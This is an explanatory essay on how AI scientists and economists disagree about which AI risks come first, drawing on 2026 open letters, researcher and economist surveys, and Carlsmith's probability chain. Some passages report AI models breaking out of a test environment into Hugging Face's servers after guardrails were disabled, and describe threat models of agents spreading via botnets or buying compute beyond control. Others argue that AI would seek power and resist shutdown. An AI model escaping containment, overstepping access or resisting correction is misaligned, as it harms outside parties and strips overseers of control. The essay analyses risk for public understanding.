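# How scientists and economists disagree about which risks from AI come first

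## The dispute and the terms it uses

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) scientists disagree, with each other and among themselves, about which risks from advanced AI the world should deal with first. Many of the scientists start with the risk that AI systems escape human control or that someone uses them to kill on a vast scale. Many of the economists start with jobs, inequality and growth, and some count the growth lost by slowing AI down as a risk in its own right. Two public statements from July 2026, about two weeks apart, show the difference.

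More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released "We Must Act Now" on 13 July. Four economists organised it, according to the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026): Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In four sentences, the signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name one risk, "large-scale job displacement", and one benefit, higher living standards, and do not use the word "extinction". Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the political left to Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning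 on AI's implications*.

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable models published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that AI development speeds up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing it. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention jobs or, strictly, extinction, although some signatories came close to mentioning extinction in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of "a deadly race towards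 an intelligence explosion".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed both lists, so they do not represent two separate camps. The law firm CMS (2026) highlighted his name on the economists' list. According to Axios, the organisers of that list won such wide agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague". Because its four sentences had to suit both Krugman and Cowen, they are poor evidence of what either man privately fears.

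### How the warnings built up

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed, though three years later Meta's chief scientist was near the top of "Pacing the Frontier". Economists signed too. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Brynjolfsson, who three years later organised a statement that leaves extinction out. Bengio signed both statements, and in July 2026 he warned against "letting market forces play out and risking leaving most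 citizens behind" (KSAT, *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact*, 2026).

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, went further and gathered almost 65,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate in economics known for doubting AI's productivity gains, signed it, according to Business Today's *‘Father of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025).

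In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are less alarming than an escape from a fully protected system because people had switched off some of the guardrails, but nobody had asked the models to attack outside companies.

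In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Much of its force came from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team,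 wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports both replies.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Berkowitz (2026) reported it the same day in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing part of the work of building the next AI, had made progress drastically faster since about that summer, he wrote. After the attack, he feared that a swarm of more capable but no better behaved agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan would put outside evaluators inside every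 leading AI company, have companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and then seek terms with authoritarian governments. He did not ask for a halt, and he thought the pause others had wanted in 2023 made little sense at the time because that year's models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. The suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive than for Coxon, who had just quit and who wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly". Even a sincere expert's 10% estimate can be wrong, though.

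### Three questions in one quarrel

People in this dispute often mix together three questions that need separate answers: how large AI's effects will be, how likely a catastrophe is, and what should get attention and money first.

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu disagree about how much AI will add to output, but they agree on what needs doing. Acemoglu has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", and Brynjolfsson has said that Acemoglu's projections puzzle him. Both still signed "We Must Act Now", as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *‘We are driving in the fog’*. AI's effect on output is also distinct from its effect on jobs. Acemoglu has doubts about the productivity gains, but he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI is likely to displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade.

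Coxon puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at 10%, Veiga reported, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. Yet Coxon left and urged other researchers to think hard about whether to simply carry on, while Hubinger stayed at a company that he believes "is trying its best". Agreeing on the odds does not settle whether it is better to withhold one's labour or to stay and try to influence the company.

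People can also agree that AI may have enormous effects but disagree about priorities. The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, granted that AI "might have big effects" but scorned the call for policymakers to act now.

Evidence on one of these questions may be almost useless for answering another. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, saw a sharp tension between this claim and the views of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The tension is milder than it looks, because low unemployment so far is compatible with mass layoffs later. It is also almost no evidence about whether anyone could stop a hostile swarm of agents. Similarly, even with a convincing proof that loss of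 control is likely, a finance ministry could not decide how to divide its budget between alignment research and retraining for laid-off clerks without also knowing what each sum of money buys and how much it cares about the people who benefit.

### What the words mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a great war or a pandemic, which humanity could survive. Nobody can rebuild after extinction as people do after a war, so anyone who gives weight to future generations will count extinction as much worse than its immediate death toll. Amodei's botnet, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and no stated deaths, would at first be too small to count even as a catastrophe in this sense.

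Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes in ways people can no longer stop or correct. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something no one had asked for, but this was not loss of control because the company detected and contained the intrusion. The usual fear is that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, will also be too capable to stop. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and thinks that most people could then die. In misuse, by contrast, the AI does what its user wants, but the user wants to cause harm, for example by starting a pandemic.

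The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, found that current systems show early signs of some of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. The experts, who were writing before the summer's break-ins, called the risk's likelihood and timing "unusually ambiguous", according to Veiga.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes a range of estimates. The highest is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but says that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

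Even as guesses, the figures are hard to compare, because people have different events and periods in mind. Hubinger meant everyone dying within ten years. Amodei, who gave a figure of 25% in 2025, meant things going "really, really badly" and gave no date. The choice of period alone can change a figure greatly. If the risk were a constant 10% per decade, the chance of surviving ten decades would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The same belief would therefore give a p(doom) of 10% for the next decade and about 65% for the next century. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant, but a percentage means little unless the speaker also gives a period and says what counts as doom.

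Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term covers both good and bad changes. Amodei expects AI to greatly speed up growth and thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also lists "serious economic disruption" among its risks, along with loss of control and misuse.

Productivity is output per unit of what goes into making it, most often per hour of work. Output per hour rises whenever a firm buys its staff more machines, so economists also use total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They cannot observe it directly. They take the growth of output and subtract whatever the growth of capital and labour can explain:

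TFP growth = output growth − a × capital growth − (1 − a) × labour growth

Here a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third in many rich countries. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%. Extra capital then explains about 1.3 points of the growth and extra labour about 0.7, which leaves 1 point for TFP. The distinction matters for AI because a country can raise its output by building many data centres, which are capital, without getting more from each unit of capital and labour it uses.

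### Who counts as a scientist or an economist

In this dispute, a scientist is someone who does or directs research on AI systems, at a university or a company. An economist is someone who does economic research for a living, regardless of employer. The labels are harder to apply to company leaders. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety listed Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, under "AI Scientists", but put Sam Altman of OpenAI under "Other Notable Figures". Brynjolfsson is also in the second group.

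Several economists work at organisations that build or test AI models. Korinek was working at Anthropic, on leave from his university, when he helped to organise the economists' statement, and Cunningham is an economist at an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI appointed Ronnie Chatterji as its first chief economist in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). By July 2026 the chief economists of both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed "We Must Act Now". Economists in such posts can see how customers use the models in more detail than most outsiders can. However, they and the scientists they work with also have employers with a large financial stake in the answer.

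Acemoglu, an economist, joined scientists in signing a call for a ban on superintelligence. It is not clear from his signature whether he fears extinction or a world with no meaningful work left for people, though his comments in July 2026 suggest the second.

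## What surveys of each profession show

The signatures on an open letter do not show how common the signatories' views are, because people who disagree do not sign. Surveys are better evidence, because the organisers write to thousands of people without knowing what they think. Several teams have asked AI researchers how likely extinction is, while teams surveying economists have mostly asked about growth and jobs.

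### AI researchers on the chance of extinction

In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure comes from a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the survey's answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals.

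All of them got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

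Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual meaning of existential risk.

| What causes the disaster, and by when | People who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
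| Human inability to control AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The version with a time limit got the lowest answers, as it should. The version about losing control of AI should also have gotten lower answers than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. Instead, it got higher ones. The four-point gap could be chance, since different people answered the two versions. But psychologists have also known for decades that people often rate an event as more likely when it comes with a plausible story about how it happens.

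A minority of respondents gave very high figures, which raised the mean for the first version to 16.2%, more than three times the median. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that the survey may have leaned towards alarm, which could happen if worried people were keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a fairly good reply. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to answer, and about 15% of some 20,000 researchers did so. People who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%, so activists did not produce that figure. But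 this agreement also makes the figure slightly less informative. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same answer as people who have studied it, 5% may be what a researcher writes down to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 1,580 researchers took part, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 70% the year before. Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk seriously, used these results to argue that the warnings are not marketing by AI companies, and the large share of unaffiliated academics supports his argument.

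He also guessed that the numbers would be higher today. He may be right, given the break-ins of July 2026, but researchers did not become more afraid of AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT had appeared and they came to expect powerful AI much sooner. The year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while the share who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

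### What worries them most

Cian O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special access to the future, and conceals how uncertain and varied their views are (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the AI Impacts surveys.

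Their own survey ran in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3,700 people answered it. The team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per reply.

The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3%. One respondent feared "massive unemployment, as this time there may be no way out". Another was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but about what armed forces, criminals and greedy companies would do with much less intelligent systems. In a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or at least balance its risks.

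The 3% figure for existential risk may understate concern about catastrophe. Replies were split among 51 categories, so none could score very high, and the team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, although a failure of alignment is the usual route to extinction in the scientists' warnings. "Malicious use" could also include terrorism with an engineered virus as well as fraud with a cloned voice. But even if every reply in these three categories was about mass death, they would add up to less than 18%, so most AI researchers in 2024 did not put catastrophe first. More than twice as many named jobs as named existential risk.

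In one survey, over half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an existential disaster, while in another from the same year, only 3% called it their main worry. One reason for the gap is that the samples differ. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral party, criticises the UCL team's response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' figure is correct for the 4,260 responses they analysed, which are about 4% of the people they wrote to.

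A poor sample cannot fully explain the mismatch, because the same mismatch appears within the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups making things like engineered viruses and 71% for worsening inequality. When the scenarios are ranked by "extreme" concern alone, a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals comes seventh.

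Another set of questions described the alignment problem in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries that an advanced AI will deliver exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

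Timing surely explains part of this. Deepfakes already exist, while the median researcher in 2023 thought machines that could do everything were a couple of decades away. Someone can consistently think that extinction would be far worse than misinformation but much less likely, and that the nearer problem deserves attention today. But anyone who gives a 10% chance that everybody will die or permanently lose power, and still worries more about fake videos, probably does not mean the 10% quite as literally as someone setting betting odds would.

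### How much the question matters

Wording also changes answers on less alarming subjects. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when they will be able to do every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing. Respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. For tasks, the even-odds date was 17 years away when the researchers named a probability and asked for a date, and 34 years away when they named dates and asked for probabilities.

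Researchers can also look more sceptical when a survey asks whether a risk is plausible rather than how probable it is. According to Grace and colleagues, another team asked 327 researchers in natural language processing in 2022 whether it was "plausible" that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 36% agreed. That same year, a majority of the AI Impacts respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, a worse outcome, at 5% or more. The two groups worked in different parts of AI, but a researcher could also consistently answer no to the first question and 5% to the second if they didn't consider a one-in-twenty chance plausible.

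Who answers a survey can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk on AI and extinction, so they were not a random sample of any wider group.

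### Economists on growth and jobs

The best survey of economists is about AI's economic effects, not which risks come first. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting competitions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts were paid $100 an hour and took about eight hours on average, so their answers are more considered than those in most surveys.

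The organisers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, it is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes research projects in days instead of years, and writes books good enough to win prizes. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

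All respondents then forecast what they expected overall and what they would expect if each scenario came true. The table gives median forecasts for the United States. Growth is the yearly average over the five years to 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid AI | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid AI |
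|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |

For comparison, US growth averaged about 2.4% over the five years to 2025. So the typical economist expects AI to become very capable but the economy to go on much as before. Even if machines beat people at most things by 2030, the economists expect growth two decades later to be only about a percentage point faster, which they attribute mainly to slow adoption and bottlenecks. Still, with growth of 3.5%, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. None of the forecasts in the table is close to explosive growth, including the AI experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario.

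The effect on work is larger. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation under rapid AI progress to AI itself, or about 10 million jobs. The economists' most popular remedy was retraining, which 72% supported, while 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, calls the participants "leading economists". Some of them are, but only two of the 69 came from the group the organisers had reserved for very well-known people, such as Nobel laureates. About 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who did not. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to underrepresented kinds of economist, which changed most results only slightly,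 but they could not correct for differences in opinion between those who finished the survey and those who did not.

Economists could raise extinction only in the written comments explaining their forecasts. Some mentioned existential risk, along with social unrest and war, as something that might hold back GDP if AI advances rapidly. A few of those who forecast the fastest growth noted that the United States might not exist by the forecast date. None of the six policies on the list was mainly meant to make AI safer. One was a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI. Another, a tax on computing power, might slow AI down, and 46% of the economists opposed it.

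The Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls a panel of well-known economists, who are scarce in Karger's sample. It has asked them whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, most agreed that AI will raise productivity but were unsure how much. Panel members say whether they agree with a statement, so the polls can show a consensus on direction but are of little use for comparing numbers.

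### What forecasters said in 2022

In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, Karger and another team asked 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 general researchers on existential risk how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The medians, which Grace and colleagues reprint, were 0.38% for the superforecasters, 3% for the AI specialists, 2% for the nuclear and biological specialists, and 4.75% for the existential-risk researchers.

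The AI experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters', but it comes from a small number of people. Its margin of error runs from about 0.5% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' range of 0.1% to 0.75%. Neither figure is directly comparable with AI Impacts' 5%. Tournament participants estimated only the chance of extinction by a set date, whereas the AI Impacts question also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. That future could easily account for one or two percentage points of the 5%.

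Nobody in any of these groups has a track record of predicting human extinction. Superforecasters are good at forecasting, but Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress by more than AI experts have. The existential-risk researchers chose their careers partly because they thought the danger was high, which helps explain why their figure was the highest.

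### The gap between the professions and the spread inside them

Karger and colleagues' study offers the best comparison of economists with people who work on AI, because both groups answered the same questions. Assuming rapid AI progress, the AI experts' median growth forecast for 2050 was 1.8 percentage points above the economists'. But the typical economist was 80% confident that growth would be between 1% and 7%, and the typical AI expert's range was 2.3% to 9.3%, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The organisers also found that differences in forecasts between the groups were small compared with those within each group.

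They also tested where the disagreement comes from. Growth forecasts spread out when everyone assumed the rapid scenario, though they should have come together if people differed only over how good AI will get. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", had argued that economic forecasts diverge mostly because people expect different things of AI's abilities. The results are evidence against that claim, at least for the long run, because people who assume equally capable AI still disagree about what it would do to an economy.

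This result may overstate the agreement between scientists and economists, for two reasons. Nearly half of the "AI experts" were policy specialists at think tanks and similar bodies, not scientists. The organisers also cut off growth forecasts at 10% a year when measuring the spread, although some experts had forecast much higher growth. The cut-off keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the measure, but it also reduces the measured disagreement between people who expect an ordinary boom and people who expect unprecedented growth.

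AI researchers are at least as divided among themselves. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 39% said faster, 35% said slower, and 27% said the current speed. More than half also thought other people's fears about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. The 5% median for extinction comes from the same survey.

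AI researchers' views differ partly by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is far more alarm than the UCL survey found, but the samples differ, since these were prominent researchers interviewed at length about this very subject. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Employer seems to matter less for views on extinction, since the median estimates of industry and university researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were both at least 5%.

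The two professions can't be compared in this way on extinction, because no good survey seems to have asked economists how likely they think it is. If the typical economist would say 5%, as AI researchers do, the two professions roughly agree on the odds and disagree about what to do. If the answer is closer to the superforecasters' 0.38%, much of the disagreement over priorities comes from different estimates of the probability. Asking a few hundred economists one of AI Impacts' questions would help a lot in finding out which is true.

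## The case for putting catastrophe first

Most people who put catastrophe first start from an argument rather than an estimated probability. The argument is roughly as follows. AI may outdo people at most tasks, and it may take over the work of building better AI, which would speed up its progress. Nobody can yet reliably give such systems the aims their developers intend, but companies and countries are racing to build them anyway. If a system powerful enough to push people aside has the wrong aims, people may get no chance to learn from the mistake.

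Bengio told a committee of Canada's parliament that terrible scenarios for AI include "creating monsters that could turn against humans", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that computer science arguments explain how this could happen.

### From capable machines to a loss of control

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes how capable the AI would have to be. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and run in millions of copies. In January 2026 he thought this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could be a year or two away, or considerably further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that by September an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the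 most famous in mathematics. This makes at least the mathematical part of Amodei's description more plausible.

These researchers worry about AI becoming more intelligent than people because intelligence gave humans power over other species. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this kind of comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People also choose how to build and train AI, whereas apes had no say in how humans evolved.

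People will have less time to make those choices well if AI does the research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures work, not discoveries, so it does not mean that research is going three or four times faster. Use is very uneven. The median researcher used about $600 of computing a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile used $7,000. But OpenAI says that its models can already do the job of a research intern, and it wants an automated researcher that can set its own questions by March 2028. It admits that it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

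This step alarmed 20 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. One company researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry". In 17 interviews, people feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers worry than of how many do. The team did not choose the 182 people it invited at random, and found some of them through contacts made at a training programme for AI safety researchers. Even in this group, people expressed technical doubts about runaway progress in 16 interviews and mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11. But only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, so most of the doubts were about speed.

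Fast progress would be less frightening if developers could choose their systems' aims. Current training methods reward a model for behaviour that developers can measure, but nobody directly sets or fully understands whatever aims the model develops. Carlsmith's main concern is that an AI with almost any long-term aim has a reason to gain power, because money, computers and influence help with nearly everything. It also has a reason to resist being switched off. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the effort. A capable AI might also behave well for years, then stop once people could no longer correct it.

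People at the top of the industry admit that they have not solved alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls a night in 2023 when early results persuaded him that "we will actually see machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". He also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the answer while they are rapidly improving themselves, which is an uncomfortable plan because it relies on the process that creates the danger.

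Competition makes it hard for companies to slow down. A safe method may be slower or more expensive than a risky one, and then a careful company loses ground to a careless one. Countries face the same problem. "We can't pause", said the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, "because the Chinese won't pause". Christiano adds that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, someone could steal it and might be less careful with it.

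The last step separates this argument from ordinary worries about technology. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by studying crashes, but if AI permanently takes power from people, nobody will be able to apply the lesson. Carlsmith expects smaller failures before that, which he calls warning shots, and thinks they could lead to recalls, new laws and even international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. The argument ends in catastrophe only if the warnings are too few, come too late, or fail to change what companies do. Rapid self-improvement makes each of these more likely, which is partly why the interviewed researchers fear it so much.

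### Threat models and tests for dangerous abilities

Safety researchers write threat models to turn a general worry into something they can check. A threat model describes who or what would do the harm, by what route, and with which abilities. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sketched one in September 2026 in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, beyond human control. Researchers studying misuse might instead start with a terrorist and ask how much a chatbot would help with a biological weapon.

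Developers can then test a new model for the abilities on the list. If it cannot do what the threat model requires, its aims hardly matter. Once it can, safety depends on its aims and its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached this point for cyberattacks. It was the first model that OpenAI itself rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, Kahn reports. OpenAI tightened its internal security because of early evidence of these abilities, but still began releasing the model in September. A company can use such tests to find out that it has started to rely on alignment and safeguards, but not whether they will work.

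### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Some researchers put a number on each step of the argument. Carlsmith wrote the best-known example in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
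|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that will not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some such systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
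| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the figures are multiplied together, changing any one of them changes the total in proportion. If the probability that alignment is difficult rises from 40% to 80%, the total doubles to about 10%. If the chance that trillion-dollar damage grows into a complete loss of human power is 10% instead of 40%, the total falls to 1.3%. Someone in late 2026 who considers the first two claims almost settled might set both to 100%, which raises the total to 9.9% if nothing else changes.

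If the systems arrive in 2027, Carlsmith's 40% on alignment is probably also too low. One reason he went no higher was that "50 years is a long time to make progress", and researchers will have had only six of those years. Carlsmith warned that people who work through a chain like this often forget to make such adjustments and treat the steps as more independent than they are. They can also push the total down just by adding steps, because few people like to put 99% on anything. He redid the calculation with three broader claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he had already spent a long time with the six-step version.

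When he put in the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six steps averaging 46% each give about 1%, and six averaging 86% give about 40%. For claims this vague, I would not call either average absurd, so the difference between them is mostly a matter of temperament.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though he also saw reasons it might be too high. The story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such stories usually turn out wrong. The people he talked to most about the subject were also already worried about it. But AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his six claims is false, so multiplying their probabilities leaves out some of the risk.

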